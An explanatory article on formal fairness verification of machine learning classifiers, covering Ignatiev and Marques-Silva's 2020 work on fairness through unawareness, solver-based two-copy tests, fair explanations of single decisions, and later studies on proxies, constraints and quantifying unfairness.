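# Formal fairness verification of machine learning models: the work of João Marques-Silva and colleagues

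## The 2020 paper and the definition of fairness it checks

Formal fairness verification uses mathematical logic to try to prove that a machine learning model meets an exact definition of fairness, or to find a specific case where it fails. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. People mostly check these models for bias by sampling, which means running the model on some cases and comparing the results for groups such as men and women. Sampling can reveal unfair treatment but can't rule it out, because the model may behave differently on untested inputs.

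*Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* appeared at CP 2020, the annual conference on constraint programming. Alexey Ignatiev of Monash University in Australia wrote it with four researchers in Toulouse: Martin Cooper, Mohamed Siala, Emmanuel Hebrard and João Marques-Silva. They argued that existing fairness methods for cleaning up data, training models and checking them were largely heuristic and gave no formal guarantees. To replace the sampling with proofs, they wrote one definition of fairness as a logical formula and used a solver to check whether it holds. They applied the same definition to whole models, single decisions, training data and the learning of new models, and called the result a first step.

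### Why Marques-Silva wants guarantees

The fairness paper is part of a longer argument, mostly about explanations. Marques-Silva, a specialist in SAT solvers (explained below), argues that an explanation of a model's decision should carry a logical guarantee, and that the popular tools provide none. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) illustrate the problem with a fictional example. A bank's AI refuses Clive a loan because his age is between 30 and 45 and his income is between 50,000 and 70,000, then grants Bessie a loan for the same reasons. They report that for some datasets and models, up to 99.7% of explanations had this defect.

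SHAP is a widely used tool that scores how much each feature (each item of information about a case) matters to a model's output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, consider a model with two yes/no features. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1, whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on feature 2. When both features are 1, feature 1 alone determines the output, yet its SHAP score is 0, while feature 2 gets 0.25. If feature 1 were gender, an auditor who trusted these scores would conclude that the model had not relied on gender, even though gender alone determined the output.

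In *Trustable Explainable AI*, an invited talk at the SAT 2026 conference and his most recent statement of the case, Marques-Silva (2026) also acknowledged some weaknesses. He sees no observable progress on computing full logical explanations for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019. And a guarantee is useful only if the program that computes it works correctly, but publicly available programs don't always work correctly.

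### Classifiers, features and solvers

A classifier is a function φ that takes a list of feature values describing a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "grant" or "refuse". Ignatiev and colleagues split the features into two groups. The protected features, written y, are those that should not affect the output, such as gender or race. The rest are unprotected and written x, so the classifier's output is φ(x, y). Someone has to decide which features are protected before any checking starts, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

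The paper's examples and experiments use only yes/no features. They represent a feature with several categories through one-hot encoding, which replaces it with one yes/no feature per category. For example, "race" becomes "Asian: yes or no", "Hispanic: yes or no" and so on. This encoding increases the number of features in the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants, from 21 to 1,073.

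A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula built from yes/no variables with "and", "or" and "not". It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate the use of such solvers on a toy neural network with two yes/no inputs. The network adds the inputs, subtracts 0.5, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero. A few equations and inequalities describe these steps. If we add the conditions that the first input is 1 and the output is 0, a solver can prove that no values satisfy all of them. A first input of 1 therefore guarantees an output of 1, whatever the second input is. Anyone can check this by hand with two inputs, but 1,073 yes/no features have up to 2^1073 combinations. A solver can cover all of them by deduction, without running the model on each.

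### Three families of definitions

A solver needs an exact definition of fairness, and the literature offers many. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) collected about twenty and grouped them into three families, which the 2020 paper adopts. They applied the definitions to a simple classifier trained on the German credit data, comparing married or divorced men with married or divorced women.

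- **Statistical measures** compare rates between groups. The classifier predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so it failed the test of equal acceptance. Among applicants whose credit really was good, it recognised 86% of the men and 86% of the women, so it passed the test of equal opportunity.
- **Similarity-based measures** compare individuals: similar people should get similar decisions. Verma and Rubin gave each test applicant an imaginary twin of the opposite gender, identical in every other feature. For 8.8% of the applicants the twin got a different result.
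- **Causal measures** need a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. In Verma and Rubin's illustration, gender influences length of employment, which influences the predicted credit score. The graph comes from the analyst and not from the classifier, and they consider it impossible to test an existing classifier against these definitions.

Statistical measures are known to miss some kinds of unfairness. A lender could accept equal shares of men and women while picking the men at random and the women by the size of their savings, and the acceptance rates wouldn't show the difference. Ignatiev and colleagues passed these measures over mainly because an acceptance rate depends on the population as well as the model. Whether twins ever get different outputs depends only on φ, which makes it a natural thing to prove. They write that statistical measures can hardly be studied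 formally at all, which seems a little strong. Once somebody writes down a probability distribution over applicants, a rate is as mathematical as anything else, though the proof is then only as good as the distribution. They set causal measures aside because, they say, researchers use them mainly to build models.

Verma and Rubin had noted that similarity-based tests are hard to apply in practice because nobody can generate every possible pair of similar people. A solver offers a way around this problem.

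### From "do not use gender" to a formula

The 2020 paper uses fairness through unawareness (FTU) as its definition of fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the older form of this definition, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected features.

The 2020 paper also traces the rule to Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), who wanted to judge a classifier by the features it uses as well as its outcomes. For *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, they asked 100 American crowd workers which features were fair to use when predicting whether an offender will reoffend. Of these workers, 95% accepted the number of prior offences and 21% accepted race. The share accepting race rose to 42% when the question stated that using it would make the prediction more accurate.

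Ignatiev and colleagues turned the rule into a condition on outputs. A model is fair if

∀x ∀y₁, y₂ : φ(x, y₁) = φ(x, y₂)

The definition requires that, for every combination x of unprotected values, the model gives the same output for any two combinations y₁ and y₂ of protected values. Two inputs that share x but differ in y and receive different outputs form a witness, and a single witness proves the model unfair.

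The 2020 paper describes the old rule as syntactic and the formula as semantic. Applying the old rule means looking for gender in the model, while applying the formula means comparing outputs, regardless of how the model is written. For example, the rule "hike if it is sunny and the student is a man, or if it is sunny and the student is a woman" breaks the old rule because it mentions gender. But it satisfies the formula because it gives the same outputs as "hike if it is sunny". Any model that satisfies the old rule also satisfies the formula, since a model that never receives gender as an input can't respond to it. The formula is an improvement for large models trained on data that includes a gender column, because gender will probably appear somewhere in such a model, and its appearance alone doesn't show whether it ever changes a decision.

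Comparing twins predates the 2020 paper. Marques-Silva and his colleagues call their formula a hard version of causal discrimination, which is the name of the twin test behind Verma and Rubin's 8.8%. That test gives a percentage over the applicants in the test set. They tightened the standard for passing to allow no exceptions on any input, including inputs that no dataset contains.

### The hiking example

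The paper's running example uses data on five students to determine when a student enjoys a hike. Gender is the only protected feature, and the authors don't say which value stands for which gender.

| Student | Gender | Sunny? | Windy? | Has classes? | Has exams? | Enjoys the hike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| e2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| e3 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
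| e4 | 0 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| e5 | 1 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Two standard software packages, scikit-learn and Orange, produced the same decision tree from this table. A decision tree classifies cases through a branching series of questions, and the only question in this one is the student's gender. It predicts a hike if gender is 1 and no hike if gender is 0. The paper then presents a different tree, which predicts a hike when it is sunny and the student has no classes.

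Both trees classify all five rows correctly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, but the formula does. Under student e1's conditions (sunny, no wind, no classes, no exams), the gender tree predicts a hike for gender 1 and no hike for gender 0. These two inputs differ only in gender, so the pair is a witness. Each of the 16 combinations of the four unprotected features yields such a pair. The tree built on sun and classes has no witness because it doesn't use gender.

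Ignatiev and colleagues attribute the tree's unfairness to the learning algorithms, not the data. No two of the five students have the same values for all four unprotected features, so a model can fit the data without treating the genders differently.

The paper doesn't mention, however, that the fair tree makes exactly the same predictions on this table as the unfair one. "Sunny and no classes" is true only of e1 and e5, who are also the only students with gender 1, so both trees predict that every student of gender 1 hikes and no student of gender 0 does. A comparison of group rates would give both trees the worst possible score. Five invented rows are not evidence about real students, but they show the pattern that critics of FTU have in mind.

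### Features that stand in for protected ones

The standard objection to FTU is that unprotected features can carry the same information as protected ones. For example, names in a résumé or a person's browsing history can reveal gender. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls removing protected features ineffective for this reason.

A classifier that never receives gender must give identical results to twins who differ only in gender, however much its other features reveal about gender. Verma and Rubin retrained their credit classifier without any gender features, repeated the twin test, and found no twins with different results. They concluded that no other feature was serving as a proxy for gender, but the test would have given the same result if one had been.

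Kusner and colleagues give an example in which obeying FTU causes unfairness. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. Members of a certain race like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple linear version, let aggressiveness be U and race A, let the preference for red be X = αA + βU, and let accidents be Y = γU. An insurer that uses only X will overcharge members of that race because they like red cars. An insurer that uses both X and A can compute Y = (γ/β)(X − αA), which subtracts the part of the preference that comes from race, so the prediction depends only on aggressiveness. Kusner and colleagues' causal definition requires that a prediction stay the same had the person belonged to a different race. By that definition only the second insurer is fair, whereas by the FTU formula only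 the first is.

How much this matters depends on where the model is used. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, cite studies in which a "blind" approach worked for specific tasks. They doubt it is suitable where protected attributes are easy to deduce from other data and there is good evidence of structural barriers against the protected group.

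Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as a protected feature. Lenders often look for such features with a mixture of personal judgement and ad hoc correlation checks, and some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. An overall correlation can miss a feature that reveals group membership only at certain values, so Sharma proposes flagging a feature if, for any one of its values, the protected group's share of the people with that value reaches a set threshold. A flagged feature may still be acceptable. Reviewers have agreed to accept credit scores, for example, even though they differ between demographic groups.

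Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge the objection when they introduce FTU. They answer that the criterion has other advantages, including a set of axioms they offer in its defence, and leave the assessment of discriminatory unprotected features to future work.

Sonna and Grastien (2025) later took up the problem in the same logical setting in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. They describe a male applicant, Yahya, whom a model trained on the German credit data rates as a good risk. The grounds that suffice for his rating include being single and wanting the loan for a car, but not his gender. However, the dataset contains no single woman who wants a loan for a car, so those grounds can apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien also prove that whenever known facts about the population allow some feature to reveal the protected one, one can build two models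 that make the same decision for every person who could really exist, only one of which has a witness against it.

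## Checking a trained model

To check a trained model, Ignatiev and colleagues ask a solver to look for twins, meaning inputs that differ only in protected features, that receive different outputs. They negate the FTU formula:

∃x ∃y₁, y₂ : φ(x, y₁) ≠ φ(x, y₂)

Any values that make this true are a witness. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the model is fair under FTU on every input.

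### The two-copy test

An auditor first writes the model as a formula. For a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf becomes an if-then condition: if the features meet the tests along the path, the output is the answer at the leaf. The auditor then adds a second copy of the formula that shares the first copy's variables for the unprotected features but has its own variables for the protected ones. Finally, the auditor adds the condition that the two copies give different outputs.

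For the hiking tree that asks only about gender, the copies output g₁ and g₂, the genders of the two imaginary students. The solver can set g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0 and choose any weather, which gives a witness of unfairness. For the fair tree, both copies output the truth value of "sunny and no classes". They share the variables for sun and classes, so different outputs would require the same statement to be true and false at once. The solver proves that this is impossible, which certifies that the tree is fair.

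The test works for any model that can be written as a formula the solver accepts. It requires full access to the model's internals, so outsiders who can only submit cases and see the results can't run it.

### One protected feature at a time

Suppose a model refuses a white man and accepts a Black woman who matches him on every unprotected feature. Suppose a Black man also matches them on those features. If the model refuses him, he and the woman form a witness in which the two people differ only in sex. If it accepts him, he and the white man form a witness in which the two differ only in race.

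The same argument works for any number of protected features. If two inputs differ only in these features and the model classifies them differently, then changing the features one at a time to turn the first input into the second must switch the output at some step. The inputs just before and after that step differ in a single protected feature. An auditor can therefore run a separate, smaller search for each protected feature, and if no search finds a witness, the model is fair for all the features together. Each witness also identifies a protected feature that affects the output.

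### Fairness as a kind of robustness

A model is robust if small changes to an input don't change its output. More exactly, the model must give every input the same output as all its neighbours, which are usually defined as all inputs within some small distance of it. An adversarial example is a neighbour that gets a different output, such as a photograph that a model misclassifies after its pixels are slightly altered.

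Ignatiev and colleagues point out that FTU is the same requirement as robustness, but with a different choice of neighbours. Under FTU, an applicant's neighbours are all inputs with the same unprotected features, whatever their protected features. An adversarial example that changes only protected features shows that the model violates FTU, so methods developed for robustness can help with fairness.

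Not all of them carry over directly. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* that researchers typically check robustness around one input, whereas a fairness certificate has to cover all inputs. For one applicant, the model's output is already known, so a single copy of the model is enough to check whether changing the protected features alters it. When the search covers all applicants, the solver has to work out both outputs, so the test needs the second copy.

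### The experiment with boosted trees

Ignatiev and colleagues tried the test on models built with XGBoost, a widely used program that trains many small decision trees and adds up their scores. They divided each of four datasets into ten parts and trained ten models per dataset, leaving out a different part each time. Each model had 50 trees per class, each at most three splits deep. They then ran the SMT solver Z3 on a laptop to test every model on each protected feature, 110 tests in all.

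| Dataset | Prediction | Protected features | Yes/no features | Tests | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | race, sex | 65 | 20 | 12.22 s | 63.77 s |
| Compas | reoffending | five race categories, female | 46 | 60 | 0.56 s | 3.37 s |
| German | credit risk | sex, age | 1,073 | 20 | 87.08 s | 1,062.32 s |
| Ricci | firefighter promotion | race | 235 | 10 | 0.36 s | 0.43 s |

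Of the 110 tests, 108 found the model unfair. The two that found it fair were both for the Compas race category "Other". The unfair results didn't surprise the researchers, since the training program had no information about which features were protected. Even the models trained on German and Ricci failed, although that training data had passed the paper's separate check for bias.

The number of features doesn't explain the running times by itself. Ricci has more than three times as many yes/no features as Adult, but its tests were over thirty times faster on average. Because 108 of the 110 searches ended with a witness, the times mostly measure how long Z3 takes to find unfairness. They are weak evidence of how long it takes to certify a fair model, which requires ruling out every pair of twins.

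### Inputs that can't exist

The solver searches all combinations of feature values, including some that describe nobody. Martin Cooper, one of the 2020 authors, returned to this problem six years later. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine a company that pays bonuses by a rule it learned from data:

(m ∧ g) ∨ (f ∧ g)

Here m means male, f means female and g means that the employee achieved their goals. Both m and f are protected. The rule pays men and women who achieved their goals, but the two-copy test still finds a witness. With g = 1, the rule pays an employee with m = 1 and f = 0 but not one with m = 0 and f = 0. In the example, every employee is either male or female but not both, so the second employee can't exist. Once we add this constraint, the rule is equivalent to g, and the company pays everyone who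 achieved their goals.

They solve this by comparing only twins who satisfy the constraints, and call this constrained FTU. The auditor adds the constraints to both copies of the model and runs the solver as before, so the test still needs only one solver call. Cooper and Bousdira also prove that a model passes if and only if it could be made to satisfy the original FTU formula by changing its outputs only on impossible inputs.

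The constrained test can also be too lenient. They describe a model with one protected feature, a, and two unprotected features, b and c. A constraint sets a to 1 exactly when one of b and c is 1 and the other is 0. The model outputs a. Once b and c are fixed, only one value of a is possible, so no input has a twin and the model passes, even though its output is always the protected feature. This can happen only when a constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. In such cases, Cooper and Bousdira prefer to judge a model by the explanations of its decisions, which the next section covers.

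Constraints also invalidate the shortcut of varying one feature at a time. Suppose a model outputs m, so it accepts every man and refuses every woman. The constraint allows only m = 1, f = 0 and m = 0, f = 1, which differ in both features. An auditor who varied one feature at a time would find no witness and would certify a model that decides on gender alone, so the auditor has to let m and f change together.

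This matters for the 2020 experiment because one-hot encoding creates constraints of this kind. If a dataset assigns each defendant to one race category, no defendant can have a 1 in two of the race columns. Ignatiev and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such combinations. Their formula for the test doesn't exclude them, though their encoding of the trees might have.

If the tests were run without constraints that exclude impossible people, some of the 108 unfair verdicts may rest only on such people. Unprotected features can cause the same problem, for example if the solver puts someone in two job categories at once, so even the verdicts on sex are open to doubt. But each model may also have a valid witness. Someone would have to rerun the tests with the constraints to find out.

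The two fair verdicts show at most that these models ignored the "Other" column. Moving a defendant from "Asian" to "Other" changes two columns, but the test changed only that one, so the verdicts don't show that the models treated defendants in the two categories the same.

### How much unfairness there is

A witness proves that a model can treat twins differently, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The check gives the same result for a model that fails on one unusual combination of features and a model that fails on half its inputs. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents a way to measure how often a model made of many decision trees fails.

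Each question in a tree splits the inputs at some value, such as an income of 300. Their method uses these splits to divide the space of all inputs into boxes. Inputs in the same box follow the same path through every tree, so they get the same output. A model whose three trees have three, four and two paths can have at most 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 boxes.

An SMT solver looks for two boxes that have different outputs, where at least one input in the first box has a twin in the second. Because the boxes have straight sides, simple arithmetic gives the part of one box whose inputs have a twin in the other. The program records this part, excludes the pair from later searches, and repeats the process until no pairs are left. Adding up the recorded parts, with any overlap counted only once, gives the exact share of inputs that have a twin with a different output.

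If the program stops early, it still gives a guaranteed range for the unfair share of the input space. For example, it may have finished with boxes covering 80% of the space and found 3% of the space to be unfair. The remaining 20% could be entirely fair or entirely unfair, so the true share lies between 3% and 23%. The program deals with large boxes first to narrow the range quickly.

Zhao and colleagues tested XGBoost models the same size as those in the 2020 experiment, with 50 trees and a depth of 3. They obtained the exact share for all ten combinations of dataset and protected feature, each in under four minutes. The highest share was 8.2%, for age in a model predicting which customers of a Portuguese bank would open a term deposit. The share for gender was 2.2% in a German credit model and 1.5% in a Compas model.

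For age in the German credit model, the share was only 0.04%. Four existing testing programs, which run the model on many inputs and look for unfair results, found between 12 and 1,930 cases in an hour. Zhao and colleagues collected almost a million in 32 seconds by sampling from the unfair parts of the boxes.

Three of the ten shares were zero, including those for race and gender on the Adult data. Ignatiev and colleagues had found all their Adult models unfair for both race and sex. Both results can be right, because the two teams prepared the data differently and trained their own models. A certificate applies only to the trained model that was checked, not to the Adult data in general.

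These percentages are also shares of possible inputs, not of people. A rare combination, such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate and four dependants, counts as much as a common one. The 8.2% for the bank model could therefore correspond to a much larger or smaller share of the bank's customers. Verma and Rubin's 8.8% for German credit, by contrast, was a share of actual applicants.

Another limitation of FTU is that it compares only people whose unprotected features match exactly, so it does not cover a man and a woman whose incomes differ by one dollar. Zhao and colleagues' method can also compare people whose numerical features differ slightly, by up to 10% of each feature's range in their tests. But any model with an income cut-off classifies some people with almost equal incomes differently, so nearly every useful model would fail this check. Zhao and colleagues therefore count only inputs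 that the model classifies with enough confidence, for instance more than 70%, an approach they take from earlier work on neural networks.

Akash and colleagues measure how severe the unfairness is for a single person. They hold the unprotected features fixed, try the possible combinations of protected ones, and count how many clearly different scores a neural network produces. A solver first finds a witness using two copies of the network, and a random search then looks nearby for worse cases. One network trained on the Adult data had 90 possible combinations of protected features, and in the worst cases found, the same person could get 19 different levels of score. On average, only about 4 of the 2,245 cases found were that bad, so an auditor who stopped at the first witness would probably have missed them.

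### Verifying rates between groups

Other researchers were already formally studying statistical measures, such as equal acceptance rates, when Ignatiev and colleagues thought this could hardly be done. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a July 2026 survey by Vidal and Ferry, describes two verifiers that came before the 2020 paper. FairSquare (2017) uses an SMT solver to find non-overlapping regions of inputs that meet a given condition, such as acceptance by the model, and adds up their probabilities. This gives upper and lower bounds on a group's acceptance rate that tighten as it runs. VeriFair (2019) samples from the model and the population until it can give an answer that is correct with high probability.

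A few months after the CP paper, *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) used a method much closer to the one Ignatiev and colleagues had chosen. It applied a 1985 extension of the SAT problem in which some variables are random, each with a given probability of being true. An existing solver calculates the probability that the whole formula is true. If the formula describes when a model accepts a person, and the probabilities describe one group of people, the result is that group's acceptance rate.

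They illustrate this with a small decision tree that decides who can get health insurance. The tree asks whether an applicant's fitness score is at least 0.61. Fit applicants need an income score of at least 0.29, while the others need at least 0.69. The tree never asks about age. But in this example younger people are fitter: 82% of those under 40 pass the fitness test, compared with 1% of those over 40. Of the under-40s, 88% meet the lower income threshold and 1% the higher one, so their acceptance rate is

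0.82 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.72

The rate for people over 40 is 18%. The tree never uses age, so the two-copy test would certify it. Both findings are correct, but a regulator concerned about older people's access to insurance would learn nothing from the certificate.

Ghosh and colleagues also found Justicia much faster than the earlier tools. It took at most one second on decision trees and simple linear models for four datasets. VeriFair took up to 296 seconds, and FairSquare failed to finish five of the eight tests within 15 minutes. On the insurance tree, the exact ratio between the two groups' acceptance rates is 0.26. Justicia's estimate was 0.25, but FairSquare and VeriFair both gave 0.99, which would mean the groups were treated almost equally. Justicia's developers ran these comparisons, but the results show that a tool built to give guarantees can still give a badly wrong answer.

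Unlike a check of FTU, Justicia relies on probabilities that have to be estimated from data. Ghosh and colleagues prove a bound on the error from this estimation, and the bound shrinks as the sample grows. Justicia's basic method also treats features as independent within a group, unless the user adds constraints to link them.

### How large a model can be

Exact verification depends on solvers. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made the leading solvers for one common class of optimisation problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. They still find a large gap between the neural networks that researchers can fully verify and those in everyday use.

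The simplest approach gives the whole network to a general-purpose solver. According to Vidal and Ferry, this works for networks with up to a few thousand ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The best current verifiers instead quickly calculate bounds on each neuron's output, and split the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. Some recent methods of this kind handle tens of thousands of neurons. These figures are for robustness tests. A fairness test has to cover the whole input space with two copies of the network, so it will probably be limited to smaller networks.

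Trees are easier to verify, but the difficulty still rises steeply with size because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially as trees are added. When Zhao and colleagues allowed small differences between twins, one of their 50-tree models, trained on data about law students, took 557 seconds to measure. However, they found that using more or deeper trees improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, on each of the five datasets. They also cite studies in which tree models outperformed neural networks on data in tables, which is how lenders and courts usually hold information about people. A model small enough to verify may therefore often be accurate enough for lending and court decisions.

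## Checking a single decision through its explanations

The two-copy test checks a whole model, but an applicant refused a loan is probably more interested in her own case. Ignatiev and colleagues offer a way to check a single decision by looking at its explanations.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is a smallest sufficient set of the applicant's feature values. "Sufficient" means that every input with these values gets the same output, whatever its other values are. "Smallest" means that removing any value destroys this guarantee. In symbols, if the input z gets the output c, an explanation is a set e of values from z such that

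∀z′ : e ⊆ z′ ⇒ φ(z′) = c

and no smaller set inside e has this property.

A program can find an explanation by starting with all the applicant's values and trying to remove each one in turn. After each removal, a solver looks for an input that matches the remaining values but gets a different output. If the solver finds one, the program puts the value back. Sonna and Grastien do this for Hawa, a fictional woman whom a small credit model rates as a good risk. Four of her ten values remain: her age, her account balance, the duration of her last credit and the purpose of the loan. Removing the values in a different order can produce a different explanation, and some decisions have a very large number of explanations.

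An explanation is fair if it contains no protected feature. A decision is existentially fair if it has at least one fair explanation, and universally fair if all its explanations are fair.

### The refused loan

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank that refuses anyone who is unemployed or a woman. They discuss an unemployed woman, but the same definitions also give an answer for the other three combinations of employment status and gender.

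| Applicant | Decision | Explanations | Existentially fair? | Universally fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed woman | refused | "unemployed"; "woman" | yes | no |
| Employed woman | refused | "woman" | no | no |
| Unemployed man | refused | "unemployed" | yes | yes |
| Employed man | granted | "employed and a man" | no | no |

The bank can tell the unemployed woman that it would have refused her even if she had been a man. She can reply that being a woman was enough to get her refused, since the bank refuses all women. Both statements are true, so the dispute is about which standard to apply. If the bank only has to give her one explanation, it can choose "unemployed" and never mention "woman".

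Checking existential fairness takes one solver call. The auditor fixes the applicant's unprotected features, lets the protected ones vary, and has the solver search for a different decision. If there is none, the unprotected values are sufficient for the decision, and removing the unneeded ones leaves a fair explanation. If there is one, no fair explanation exists, because any explanation that uses only unprotected features would also fit an applicant who gets a different decision.

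Existential fairness is therefore the twin test applied to one person. When gender is the only protected feature, the auditor can run the model on the applicant and her twin. Unlike the test of a whole model, this doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Why FTU makes every decision universally fair

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that a model satisfies FTU exactly when all its decisions are universally fair.

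If a model violates FTU, some pair of twins gets different outputs. Any explanation of one twin's decision must then contain a protected feature, because otherwise the other twin would match the explanation and have to get the same output. The decision therefore isn't universally fair.

Now suppose a decision with output c has an explanation containing a protected feature. If we remove the protected values from this explanation, the remaining values can't be sufficient, because an explanation has no surplus values. So some input matches the remaining values but gets a different output. If we give that input the protected values we removed, it matches the full explanation, so its output becomes c. The original and changed inputs differ only in protected features, so they form a witness.

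We can apply this to the unemployed woman's explanation, "woman". Removing it leaves no conditions, so we can choose any applicant with a different result, such as the employed man who gets a loan. If we change his gender, the bank refuses him. Her explanation thus leads to a witness consisting of two employed people, which shows that the bank's model is unfair even though her own twin would also have been refused.

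### Decision bias and classifier bias

Darwiche and Hirth proved matching theorems in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (February 2020), some months before the CP paper. They call a decision biased if a twin gets a different decision, and prove that this happens exactly when every explanation contains a protected feature. A decision is therefore unbiased in their sense when it is existentially fair. They call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision, and prove that this happens exactly when some explanation of some decision contains a protected feature.

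In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features. Bob, a man from a rich hometown, has good grades but failed the exam. His admission has two explanations, "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich hometown". Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased.

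Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her explanations are "good grades and passed the exam" and "good grades and rich hometown". Her admission is unbiased, because anyone with her grades and exam result gets in. But her second explanation proves that the classifier is biased. It leads to a witness, which is a pair of women, Heather and Nancy, who both have good grades but failed the exam. The college admits Heather, who comes from a rich hometown, and rejects Nancy, who doesn't.

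Bob's case also shows that auditors can't check a single decision by varying one protected feature at a time, although this works for a whole model without constraints. Bob's gender and hometown are each enough to get him in, so he keeps his place if we change only one of them and loses it only if we change both.

Darwiche and Hirth convert the classifier into a special kind of logical circuit. From the circuit they can build one formula that combines all the explanations of a decision, even if there are too many to list. Building the formula takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, so the main difficulty is obtaining a circuit of manageable size.

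### Why one decision can be harder to check than the whole model

A problem is in the complexity class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. FTU is in coNP because a witness proves that a model fails, and a program can check the witness by running the model twice. Existential fairness of one decision is also in coNP, because a twin with a different output proves that the decision fails.

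Universal fairness of one decision has no obvious proof of this kind. An auditor could present an explanation that contains gender, but someone would then have to check that it guarantees the output for every matching input, which is itself a coNP problem. Ignatiev and colleagues express universal fairness as

∀e ⊆ z ∀z″ ⊇ e∖y ∃z′ ⊇ e : φ(z′) ≠ c or φ(z″) = c

where e∖y is the set e without its protected values. The formula requires that whenever a set of the applicant's values guarantees the output, the set still guarantees it without the protected values. Problems of the form "for every A there is a B", with a condition that a program can check quickly, make up the class Π₂ᵖ. Their opposites, of the form "there is an A such that for every B", make up Σ₂ᵖ.

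Surprisingly, checking one decision is harder than checking all of them, because a witness that proves the whole model unfair may be irrelevant to that decision. The bank treats employed men and women differently, for example, yet its refusal of the unemployed man is universally fair. To show that a particular decision is not universally fair, an auditor needs an explanation built from that applicant's own values. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found the same pattern for neural networks, where proving that a feature appears in no explanation of one decision is harder than proving this for all decisions at once.

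Ignatiev and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that checking the universal fairness of one decision is Π₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in Π₂ᵖ. A theorem published the following year appears to settle the question. In *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), including Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, proved that deciding whether a given feature value occurs in some explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for DNF classifiers, or at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ. DNF classifiers output 1 when at least one of several lists of conditions is met, like the bank's rule for refusals.

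They only sketch the proof. It starts from a set of statements that can't all be true. Deciding whether a given statement belongs to some smallest contradictory group was already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-hard. They build a classifier that has a switch for each statement and outputs 1 if at least one switched-on statement is false. If the switched-on statements contradict each other, at least one of them is always false, so the classifier always outputs 1. A smallest set of switches that guarantees this output therefore corresponds to a smallest contradictory group.

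The 2021 theorem is about explanations in general, so its link to fairness is an inference. A decision fails universal fairness exactly when a protected feature occurs in one of its explanations. With a single protected feature, checking whether this happens is the problem that Huang, Izza and colleagues proved Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Checking whether the decision is universally fair is the complementary problem, so it is Π₂ᵖ-hard. Ignatiev and colleagues had already shown that it belongs to Π₂ᵖ, so it is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

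These results describe the worst case, and nobody has proved that coNP and Π₂ᵖ differ. Some kinds of model are much easier to check.

For a single decision tree, Huang, Izza and colleagues give a fast way to find which features occur in some explanation of a decision. For each leaf with a different answer, the program lists the features that an applicant would have to change to reach it. It then discards any list that contains all of a shorter one. The features in the remaining lists are exactly those that occur in some explanation. Written as a tree, the bank's rule has only one leaf that grants a loan, and only employed men reach it. The unemployed woman would have to change both her employment and her gender, so gender occurs in one of her explanations. It occurs in none of the unemployed man's, because he would have to change only his employment.

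In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure for monotonic models, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the output. A SAT solver proposes a set of the applicant's values that includes the protected one. The program runs the model twice, once with all other features at their lowest and once with them at their highest. If the outputs differ, the set isn't sufficient, and the next proposal must include a value this one left out. If they agree, the program also lets the protected feature vary and repeats the two runs. If the outputs now differ, every explanation inside the set contains the protected feature, and the search ends. Otherwise, the next proposal must leave out at least one of the unprotected values in this set. If the solver runs out of proposals, the protected feature occurs in no explanation.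 The problem is still NP-hard for these models, so the number of rounds can be large.

### What constraints change

Cooper and Bousdira extend explanations to cases where some combinations of feature values are impossible. Under their definition, an explanation has to guarantee the output only for inputs that can exist. They also discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more.

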